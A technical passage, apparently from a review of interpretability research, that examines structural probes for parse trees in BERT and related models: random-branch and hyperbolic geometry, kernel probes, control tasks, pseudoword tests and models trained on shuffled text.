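In the exact construction, no two links may share a direction, so the directions must be chosen together. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions work almost as well. In their *random-branch embedding*, the root is at the origin, and each other word is at the position of the word it depends on plus a random vector. The vector has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its squared length is close to 1, and the dot product of two such vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The only information about the tree needed to place a word is which word it depends on.

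The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Two words at tree distance m differ by m independent random steps, some of them reversed, so each coordinate of the difference is normal with variance m/d. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has mean v and variance 2v². Adding up d such squares gives

mean = d × m/d = m

variance = d × 2(m/d)² = 2m²/d

and a standard deviation of m√(2/d). Coenen and colleagues print √(m/2k) instead, but the distribution in their own proof leads to m√(2/d). The correct error grows in proportion to the tree distance, not to its square root. In 1,024 dimensions, a tree distance of 1 comes out as 1 ± 0.04 and a tree distance of 10 as 10 ± 0.44. In 64 dimensions, the figures are 1 ± 0.18 and 10 ± 1.8, so linked words would still usually be closer than words two links apart, but long distances would be blurred.

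Diego-Simón and colleagues found that in BERT, two links of the same grammatical type are more alike in direction than two links of different types, so BERT's steps are not random in this sense. The pattern appears even with an ordinary structural probe, and is much stronger with the polar probe, which is also trained on link types.

Giving every link of the same type the same direction even conflicts with exact tree distances. In "The cat chases the mouse", let "chases" be at the origin, "cat" at e₁ and "mouse" at e₂. If both determiner links point along e₃, the two determiners are at e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₃. Their squared distance is 2, but their tree distance is 4. The parse tree can still be recovered because linked words remain the closest pairs. This may be why the extra training did not change the polar probe's UUAS.

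A second departure from randomness is in how the space encodes depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, found that a single direction in BERT-large's embedding space gave a correlation of 0.822 with the depth of words in the tree. In a random-branch embedding, any one direction would hold only a tiny share of the squared length and track depth loosely. Part of the correlation may come from parts of speech, since verbs tend to be near the root and articles far from it.

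### Drawings of probed sentences

Coenen and colleagues compared BERT with the ideal shape by taking embeddings from layer 16 of BERT-large, multiplying them by Hewitt and Manning's probe matrix, and using PCA to plot each sentence in two dimensions. They found t-SNE and UMAP plots harder to interpret. A solid line joins each pair of words linked in the parse tree, and its colour shows how far their distance in the full space departs from the tree distance. Dotted lines join words that are not linked but are much closer than the tree predicts.

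For "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they compared BERT's picture with three others: an exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, a random-branch embedding, and a control with every word in a random position. It resembled the first two but not the control.

The resemblance is weak evidence about BERT, because Hewitt and Manning fitted the matrix to produce this shape, and the solid lines came from the human-made parse. A fairer control would also use a fitted probe, but on vectors with little grammatical information. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, drew such a picture from ELMo's input vectors and called the resulting tree meaningless. An untrained network would be a harder control to beat, because its vectors also reflect word order.

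### Uneven links and close prepositions

In the ideal embedding, every link has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues calculated the average squared length for each grammatical relation in BERT and found values from about 1.2 to 2.5. The shortest links included those between a verb and its particle, as in "give up", and those between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause. The longest included passive auxiliaries, fixed multiword expressions and loosely attached clauses. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that traditional dependency grammar lacks.

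The steps can differ in length and still be at right angles to each other. If a link has weight w and its step has length √w, the squared distance between two words is the sum of the weights along the path between them. BERT might therefore encode a weighted tree. But we can't tell from the averages alone whether the lengths differ for this reason or a simpler one, such as how far apart the words usually are in the sentence or how rare a relation was in the data used to fit the probe.

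The lengths also do not indicate how well the probe recovers a relation. The passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions that Vigneaux and colleagues recovered easily have some of the longest links, and the adverbial clauses that they rarely recovered have some of the shortest. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, but their results do not necessarily conflict, because a long link can still be the shortest one to a word, and the probe can miss a short link when a wrong one is even shorter.

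Vigneaux and colleagues found that the share of links recovered drops steeply over the first few words of linear distance and then levels off, though the pattern varies by relation. For negation, copulas and auxiliaries, the share falls almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the distance. The logarithm fits poorly for clauses that serve as objects and for conjunctions such as "and".

Prepositions deviate in another way, appearing unexpectedly close in the drawings to words they relate to, as "of" does to "part". This may come partly from a mismatch between two annotation schemes. Hewitt and Manning fitted their probe to Stanford Dependencies, in which "of" in "reserves of 21 million barrels" depends on "reserves", and "barrels" depends on "of". In Universal Dependencies, "barrels" depends on "reserves", and "of" depends on "barrels".

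Some relation names in Coenen and colleagues' chart of link lengths, such as "compound:prt", come from Universal Dependencies. If their drawings used the same scheme, even a perfect probe would seem to put "of" too close to "reserves", at a squared distance of 1 instead of 2, and "barrels" too far from "reserves", at 2 instead of 1. Linked nouns were indeed often too far apart in the drawings. Measuring the lengths again with the trees used to fit the probe would show how much of the deviation comes from BERT.

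### Hyperbolic and kernel probes

Chen and colleagues asked whether a curved space would suit BERT's trees better. They used the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, where the same change in radius covers more distance nearer the edge. A point at radius 0.5 is a hyperbolic distance of 1.1 from the centre, a point at 0.9 is 2.9 away, and a point at 0.99 is 5.3 away. Volume grows exponentially with hyperbolic distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a full tree grows with its depth.

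Their probe multiplies each embedding by a matrix to get 64 numbers, maps the result into the ball and applies a second matrix there. It is trained to match squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances. The UUAS rose from 79.8% to 83.7% for layer 7 of BERT-base, and from 81.7% to 85.9% for layer 16 of BERT-large. The gains were greater for long sentences and for relations that join distant words. For ELMo's input vectors, the score fell slightly, from 26.8% to 25.8%, so the new probe does not raise the score for every kind of input. When Chen and colleagues gradually flattened the space, the scores approached those of the ordinary probe, which suggests that the curvature caused the gains.

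Both probes use squared distances, which allow the parse tree of any sentence of up to 65 words to be embedded exactly in 64 flat dimensions. Chen and colleagues attribute the ordinary probe's lower scores to the difficulty of modelling trees in ordinary space, but that difficulty concerns plain distances. A likelier reason is that BERT's vectors deviate from the ideal shape in ways that a curved map can partly correct but a single matrix cannot. Chen and colleagues also caution that they cannot conclude that the syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

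If every sentence's tree had its root at the origin, one matrix could provide both tree distances and depths. When Chen and colleagues fitted a single ordinary matrix to both tasks on BERT-base, UUAS fell from 79.8% to 73.8%, and the share of roots identified correctly from 88.0% to 83.3%. The roots of BERT's trees may lie in different places from sentence to sentence. Shifting a whole tree doesn't change the distances between its words, but it does change the lengths of their vectors.

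White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the single matrix B and changed the distance formula to

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This Gaussian kernel adds no entries to the matrix. On the final layer of multilingual BERT, it raised the UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly.

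The formula undermines that conclusion. If 2σ² = 1, the kernel turns squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 into 1.26, 1.73 and 1.99. Their order is unchanged, and the minimum spanning tree depends only on the order. With the same matrix B, the kernel probe and an ordinary linear probe therefore find the same tree, so the kernel must have helped by leading training to a different matrix. Because d² never reaches 2, the kernel cannot match long tree distances, and training concentrates on words that are close in the tree. White and colleagues note this effect, and in English the correlation with tree distances fell from 0.738 to 0.721. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had seen the same trade-off when they changed only the loss.

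The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. White and colleagues' formula for the linear probe uses plain distance instead of squared distance. If they also fitted it that way, they were comparing the kernel probe with one that can't exactly reproduce the distances in any branching tree.

They also suggest that the kernel works well because it resembles attention. For transformed vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² equals 2 − 2x·y, so the exponential in the kernel is proportional to the exponential of a dot product, as in the softmax. The parallel is inexact, because attention computes queries and keys with two different matrices, and the transformed vectors need not have equal lengths.

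### Separate subspaces for sense and syntax

To test their hypothesis of separate subspaces, Coenen and colleagues multiplied the matrices of their sense probe, A, and the syntax probe, B, and examined the singular values of the products AᵀB and ABᵀ. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in each of its main directions. They fell to zero faster for the products than for either matrix alone. The researchers took this to suggest that the probes are orthogonal, meaning that they use perpendicular sets of directions.

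Two identical probes could pass this test. If A and B were the same matrix, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the singular values of ABᵀ would be 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. These fall faster even though the two subspaces are the same. Also, when each row of a probe's matrix is a direction in the embedding space, as in the structural probe's B, only ABᵀ compares those directions. The other product compares the probes' output coordinates, which are arbitrary because rotating a probe's output doesn't change its distances.

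A sounder test would replace each matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The singular values of the product would then be the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. The test would also need a baseline, because random subspaces are nearly perpendicular when the space is large. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines average k/d, a formula given in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies an unrelated question about language models.

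For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average about 0.08, so values that small would not be evidence that BERT keeps sense and syntax apart. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives the distribution of these angles for large spaces, which puts the largest squared cosine here at about 0.31. If BERT does keep sense and syntax in separate subspaces, the values should be clearly below this whole range.

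Limisiewicz and Mareček provide better evidence. They used the fact that any probe matrix can be split into a rotation of the embedding space, a stretching of each rotated coordinate and a final rotation, which does not affect distances. They trained one rotation shared by several tasks, with separate stretching factors for each task. A factor near zero means that the task does not use that coordinate. The tasks were to predict distances, and the corresponding depths, for the dependency tree, WordNet's tree of "is-a" relations, word position and randomly generated trees.

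For each pair of distance tasks, the table shows how many of the 1,024 coordinates in layer 16 of BERT-large each task used and how many both used. The last column gives the overlap expected if each task's coordinates were chosen at random.

| Tasks | Coordinates used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree, WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Dependency tree, position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
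| WordNet, position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Dependency tree, random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |

The zero in the first row is striking because the training did not directly reward separation and because the dependency and position tasks shared more coordinates than expected by chance. Sharing the rotation reduced accuracy only slightly. The best correlation for dependency distances was 0.832 when Limisiewicz and Mareček trained all tasks together, compared with 0.842 when they trained that task alone.

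But the WordNet task tests how closely two different words are related, such as "dog" and "animal", not which sense a word has. The researchers looked up each word by its dictionary form, so the noun "bark" had the same place in the WordNet hierarchy whether it meant a sound or part of a tree. The separation was also weaker in the first layer and almost disappeared in the last. Coenen and colleagues could distinguish senses best in the last layer of BERT-base. Limisiewicz and Mareček limit their claim to these two structures and do not rule out overlap under other annotations.

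Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied whole sentences. They trained transformations to put sentences with the same grammatical template close together in one block of coordinates, and paraphrases close together in another. They then measured each block's advantage over the other at finding its own kind of match, as a share of its accuracy. Only sorting the existing coordinates into blocks gave an advantage of 33% for syntax and 16% for meaning. Allowing a rotation raised these to 85% and 67%. Single coordinates therefore mix information about syntax and meaning, much of which perpendicular subspaces can separate. Because the method is designed to make the blocks distinct, the evidence for this separation is how well they work on new sentences.

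Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to remove syntactic and semantic information separately from the sentence vectors of DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntactic centroid, and averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic centroid. They then subtracted from each sentence's vector its component along one of the centroids. Removing the semantic component hardly affected how similar grammatically matched sentences were, while removing the syntactic component had a stronger effect on how similar paraphrases were.

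If syntax and meaning occupied perpendicular subspaces, removing either should leave the other intact. The asymmetry therefore supports only a partial separation, at least in this model. A sequence of parts of speech also describes grammar in less detail than a parse tree does.

### Tree-like geometry from word co-occurrence

Why training should produce tree-shaped geometry at all is better understood for WordNet's "is-a" relations than for parse trees. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from how often words appear near each other in text. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together, they define

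Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive when two words occur together more often than their frequencies predict. Earlier work had shown that the main patterns, or eigenvectors, of this matrix approximately determine word2vec's vectors. Nava and Wyart assume that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between two words in WordNet's tree and shrinks as that distance grows. The averages they measured support this, although individual pairs scatter around them.

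A tree with only "organism", "plant" and "animal" illustrates the consequence. Let a, b and c be the values of M at tree distances 0, 1 and 2. The matrix is

(a, b, b)
(b, a, c)
(b, c, a)

and multiplying it by the pattern (0, 1, −1) gives (a − c) times the same pattern. This is therefore an eigenvector, and it places "plant" and "animal" on opposite sides of zero. For larger trees with two branches at every node, Nava and Wyart prove that the strongest pattern has the same sign for every word, and that the leading patterns after that separate large branches before smaller ones. In their example, the second pattern separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

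The researchers tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading patterns in word2vec's vectors matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The same was true of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the static vectors that this left-to-right model uses to score possible next words. The theory also reproduces a finding by Park and colleagues that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the vector of the general concept. This geometry can therefore arise without a special mechanism for representing hierarchies.

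In the resulting geometry, squared distance levels off as tree distance grows, instead of increasing in proportion to it as in a Pythagorean embedding. For the organism example, Nava and Wyart fitted M = 1.967 exp(−1.235t), where t is the tree distance. In the idealised theory, M gives the dot products between word vectors, so the squared distance between two words is 2 × 1.967 × (1 − exp(−1.235t)). This gives 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for tree distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula has the same form as White and colleagues' kernel distance, applied to an exact Pythagorean embedding of the tree.

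WordNet has one fixed tree for the whole vocabulary, but each sentence has its own parse tree, so a single table of co-occurrences cannot determine parse trees. The theory also leaves out context, ambiguous words and how transformers learn. Vigneaux and colleagues have evidence that co-occurrence is not enough for parse trees. They repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences whose words had been shuffled, which preserves co-occurrences but destroys the grammar, and none of their results carried over.

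## Controlled tests of what the tree probe detects

A structural probe could recover parse trees for several reasons. The model may compute something close to the tree and store it in its embeddings. The probe may instead have learned English grammar from the parsed sentences used to fit it, and get little more from the embeddings than the words and their order. Or the probe may rely on cues that usually accompany a grammatical link, such as two words being close together. Hewitt and Manning's comparison with an untrained network shows that training the model adds something, but doesn't identify what. Researchers have tried to find out by varying the labels, the probe, the words, the sentence structure and the model's training text.

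### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task without linguistic content. In this *control task*, each distinct word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels, "dog" might get label 17 and "barked" label 3. A language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its embedding and memorising that word's label.

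For parse trees, the real task is to choose the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three answers: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. Suppose "old" gets "itself", "dog" gets "first" and "barked" gets "last". In "The old dog barked loudly", the correct answers for these words are then "old", "The" and "loudly".

*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results, in percent, for probes on ELMo's first layer.

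| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tree links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree links | Small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For each word i, the bilinear probe gives every word j the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a fitted matrix, and chooses the word with the highest score. On parts of speech, the linear probe and the network are almost equally accurate, but the network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On tree links, even the bilinear probe learned most of the arbitrary rules.

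Limiting the part-of-speech network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the input during training, did not reliably make the networks more selective, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between embeddings. A linear probe identified parts of speech almost equally well from ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and from an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the untrained network (20.6). Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe probably relied less on memorised words there.

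Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe. Their control task for links would not suit it, because the random rules do not produce trees. The bilinear probe is the closest guide, since the structural probe's distance expands to

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2hⱼᵀBᵀBhᵢ

The last term is a bilinear score with A = BᵀB. A must be symmetric, and its rank is at most 64 if B has 64 rows, while Hewitt and Liang allowed a rank of up to 1,000 by default. The structural probe should therefore memorise less than the bilinear one, though this is inferred from the probe's form, not measured.

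Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test probes that distinguish successful from unsuccessful states along a model's chain of reasoning. States at some positions are successful more often than at others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. An equivalent control for parse trees would compare linked and unlinked pairs of words that are equally far apart in the sentence.

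### The case for more powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating the *mutual information* between a label T, such as a grammatical relation, and an embedding R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

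H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but every probe gives an upper limit on it. If the probe assigns the correct label a probability q, the average of −log₂ q equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative. Suppose H(T) is 4.5 bits, and one probe leaves 1 bit of uncertainty while a better one leaves 0.5. The embeddings must then contain at least 4 bits about the label, of which the weaker probe recovered only 3.5. This definition does not distinguish between saying that the probe "learned the task" and saying that the embeddings "encode" it.

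Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, embeddings contain exactly as much information about the parse tree as the sentence itself if every word occurrence has a unique embedding, because the sentence can then in principle be recovered from the embeddings. The same would hold for an untrained network with unique embeddings, so a perfect probe could not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept that such a probe would teach us about language and not about the model. They suggest studying how *easily* a property can be extracted, but do not define ease.

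Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a static vector, in 11 languages. In English, the uncertainty H(T) about the type of a dependency link was 4.48 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit and BERT reduced it to 0.45. The paper describes this as a gain of 12%, the largest in any language, because the difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of 4.48. But context also removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left, and by that measure BERT's contribution looks much larger. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six languages, which the researchers attribute to limited training data. A true gain cannot be negative, so even powerful probes give only rough estimates.

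Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity itself. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Selecting for selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although knowing a language involves a lot of memory. Control labels also ignore context, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

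*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its own method, which prompts a model for the labels, reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with embeddings from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with those from its second, so the embeddings must have caused the difference.

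The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the embeddings are equivalent ways to control a probe. The two sides also have different aims. Hewitt and Manning asked whether a single linear transformation is enough, and restricting the probe to one matrix is appropriate for that question.

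But a simple probe can still exploit simple cues. If a matrix can extract each word's part of speech and position from the embeddings, the probe may learn that "the" usually belongs to a noun shortly after it. Ruling this out requires changing the test sentences, because restricting the probe is not enough.

### Sentences with pseudowords

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" has clear grammar but an absurd meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, went further and replaced real words with pseudowords, strings that look like English but have no meaning. They took one-syllable pseudowords from a database subset that an earlier study had checked for plausibility, and added regular English endings. They substituted these for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same grammatical form in the test sentences of the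 English Web Treebank, a parsed corpus of web text. For example, "The old dog barks" might become "The glay trusp florbs", which has the same parse tree. They call such sentences *Jabberwocky* sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

They fitted the structural probe and the *perceptron probe* to ordinary sentences and tested each on both versions. The perceptron probe is the 2020 variant that trains the same kind of matrix to get the links right instead of the distances. They reasoned that a probe that depended only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

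Every probe did worse on the pseudowords. With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fastText vectors combined with position vectors.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell evaluated the structural probe by distance correlation and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words. For each sentence length, this baseline combines the most frequent links between positions in the training trees into one tree, so every 12-word sentence gets the same tree. BERT's lead over the baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell below the baseline and, at 0.580, even scored slightly lower than a chain linking each word to the next, which scored 0.584.

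The baseline scores the same on both versions, so BERT's correlation fell by 0.041. This is a modest drop in absolute terms, but it is more than half of BERT's lead, which was small even on ordinary sentences. Guessing the same tree for every sentence of a given length already gets right most of the distance ordering that this metric measures. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note how much undirected, unlabelled trees simplify grammar. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of link raises the number to over a billion.

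They concluded that the probes partly rely on meaning and that researchers should not cite them as evidence about syntax. They drew no conclusion about whether the models encode syntax, because the weakness may lie in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on sentences without semantic cues, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

Replacing real words with pseudowords also removes grammatical information. A real verb such as "give" is known to take two objects, but nothing comparable is known about "florbs", which could even be a plural noun until the rest of the sentence shows otherwise. BERT also has to build the word from fragments, and the resulting embedding may be unlike any that the probe was fitted on. The 15.4-point drop could come from any of these changes, so it may not be due entirely to the loss of meaning.

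The probe had never seen the pseudowords, so it could not have memorised how they behave. BERT's remaining 20-point advantage over word and position vectors must therefore have come from the context, such as the function words and endings that the substitution left in place.

### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues kept real words and varied sentence structure. They fitted structural and polar probes to layer 16 of BERT-large and of two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They tested the probes on ordinary web text and on 80,000 artificial sentences, where they could vary one feature at a time.

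In ordinary text, accuracy fell with the depth of a link in the tree as well as with linear distance. At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as the raw embeddings without any fitted transformation. These factors often go together, and the artificial sentences help to separate them:

- "The mouse quickly and silently moves" has adverbs between the subject and its verb, but no other noun that might be mistaken for the subject. A distance of three words was enough to lower the accuracy for this link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.
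- "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" adds depth while each subject stays next to its verb. Accuracy declined with depth here too, but partly recovered for the last clause.
- "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" sets the two factors against each other. "Fox" and "protects" are the deepest pair but stand side by side, while "mouse" and "moves" are the shallowest pair and the furthest apart. The probes did better on the deeper pairs, so distance mattered more than depth.

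For adjacent pairs like "fox" and "protects", the raw embeddings did as well as the probes. The probes' success on such pairs is therefore poor evidence for a special syntactic subspace.

Nearby nouns caused errors even in short sentences. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree can't contain a loop, so the parse must then leave out the true link between "mouse" and "cat". For such sentences, wrong parses outnumbered correct ones in the main experiment. BERT-large, which also has access to later words, did somewhat better.

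The errors depended on grammar as well as distance. The polar probe found the subject more often when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" agrees with the verb. A rule that used only word order and parts of speech and ignored number could not produce this effect, because "The mouse by the cat moves" differs only in the number of the second noun. Errors were also more frequent when the verb form was ungrammatical. People also make more mistakes with intervening nouns and ungrammatical verbs, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial, because the probes fail on sentences that people find easy.

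The predictability of the words had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured it as *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives a word after the preceding text. In ordinary text, accuracy was almost the same for predictable and surprising words. In the artificial sentences, surprisal had only small effects, which ran in opposite directions for the two linked words. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes should be less affected by nonsense than by long or deep links.

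The pseudoword results suggest otherwise, but both findings can be right, because a surprising word in ordinary text is usually still a familiar one. Even if "philosophises" is unexpected in "The old dog philosophises", the model has information about how the word behaves in other sentences. It has no such information about a pseudoword. Low sensitivity to surprisal shows that the probes can work without expected words, but they may still depend on familiar ones.

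These tests also do not show where the bias towards nearby words comes from. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may learn it from its training sentences, in which most links are short, that a linear transformation may distort a curved representation, or that the models may fail to encode some structures. Fitting the probe to sentences with more long links would test the first suggestion. Despite the errors, both probes recovered links in ordinary text far more accurately than raw embeddings or a baseline built from word positions.

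### Accuracy by grammatical relation

An overall UUAS hides differences that Vigneaux and colleagues found between kinds of links, such as those in fixed expressions and those between clauses. They looked for properties, such as the distance between linked words, that predict the share of links recovered for each of the Penn Treebank's 42 grammatical relations. For 90% of adverbial clauses, the linked words are up to 17 positions apart, while the links in fixed expressions such as "as well as" are almost all between neighbouring words.

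Their other main predictor is the variety of words that can serve as the head, the word on which the other depends. They measured it with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links with x as the head, and Z(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the static vectors for x and y, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has two possible heads, each occurring half the time. If their similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each and H is only 0.15 bits, so two near-synonyms count as little more than one word.

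For BERT-base, the fitted equation was

share recovered = 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 m + 0.163 s

where m is the average logarithm of the linear distance and s its standard deviation. One additional bit of variety among the heads lowers the predicted share by about 8 percentage points. Doubling every distance lowers it by about 17, taking the logarithms as natural ones. A greater spread raises the share, because at the same average it comes with more short links, which are easier to recover.

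The same three effects appeared in all five models, including the left-to-right GPT-2 and GPT-J, although the effect of spread was not statistically reliable in ModernBERT. Together, the three effects accounted for 61% to 75% of the differences among relations. Variety among the dependents, the other ends of the links, had no comparable effect.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "subject of" as an abstract relation, the choice of verb should not matter. That is plausible, but the probe itself could also cause the effect. The probe must fit all heads with one matrix, which is harder when a relation's heads are scattered across the embedding space, even if the model handles every case well. The regression also compares only 42 relations, which differ in many other ways.

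The breakdown shows which part of the overall score is weak evidence for syntax. As Vigneaux and colleagues point out, a model could recognise "as well as" or "was sold" from short sequences of words, without a general representation of grammar. For clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies", the distance between the linked words varies more than for any other relation, yet the probe is almost equally accurate at every distance. A probe that only linked nearby words would be less accurate at longer distances. In newspaper text, though, many such clauses may depend on "said" or a similar verb, which would make the head easy to identify.

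### Models trained on shuffled text

Another way to test for syntax is to remove word order from the text the model learns from. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence. Other versions kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. For another, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the words in each sentence were unrelated. They then fitted probes on ordinary sentences from the Penn Treebank to predict which word each word depends on. The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe was correct.

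| Training text | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Shuffled groups of up to four words | 66.5 | 85.6 |
| Shuffled words | 57.2 | 79.4 |
| Words drawn at random | 57.3 | 80.1 |

The last row is the clearest evidence in this debate that a probe can learn grammar from its own training data. A model trained on random words could not have learned English syntax, but a probe on its embeddings still found the right word four times out of five. The second row suggests that this kind of score hardly depends on word order beyond short phrases. Both probes are closer to a full parser than the structural probe is, so their scores do not apply directly to it. The shuffled models also did much worse than the ordinary one on most tests of whether they prefer grammatical words, a difference the probe scores understated.

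In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues showed that the shuffling had not removed all traces of word order. They gave a linear classifier the embeddings of two words from an ordinary sentence, and it correctly identified which word came first 80% of the time for the ordinary model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for a model without position vectors.

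They found several reasons. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting the rarer ones into pieces, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. In short sentences, some words that were originally neighbours also end up next to each other by chance. Even shuffling the pieces themselves left a weak signal, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

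Ravishankar and colleagues then fitted bilinear probes and sorted the links by length. The shuffled model came closest to the ordinary one on links between adjacent words and fell further behind on longer links. Its good overall score therefore depends partly on the many short links in English text. This pattern agrees with the distance effects in ordinary models and makes the shuffled models a poor example of embeddings without word order.

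Sinha and colleagues' fully shuffled model was also the only one to which Vigneaux and colleagues' results did not carry over. The structural probe reached a UUAS of at most 9.3% on this model, against 81.5% on BERT-base, and the effects of distance and varied heads disappeared or changed sign. Vigneaux and colleagues concluded that these effects are not artefacts of the scoring method or properties of the treebank alone.

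The 9.3% is surprisingly low. A random tree over n words contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so on average it recovers 2/n of the true links, or 10% for a 20-word sentence. The structural probe therefore did no better than chance on the shuffled model. Yet Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 26.8% of links even from ELMo's input vectors, which contain no context or word order, and far more from an untrained network. Ravishankar and colleagues could also predict a word's position fairly well from the shuffled model's embeddings with a linear formula.

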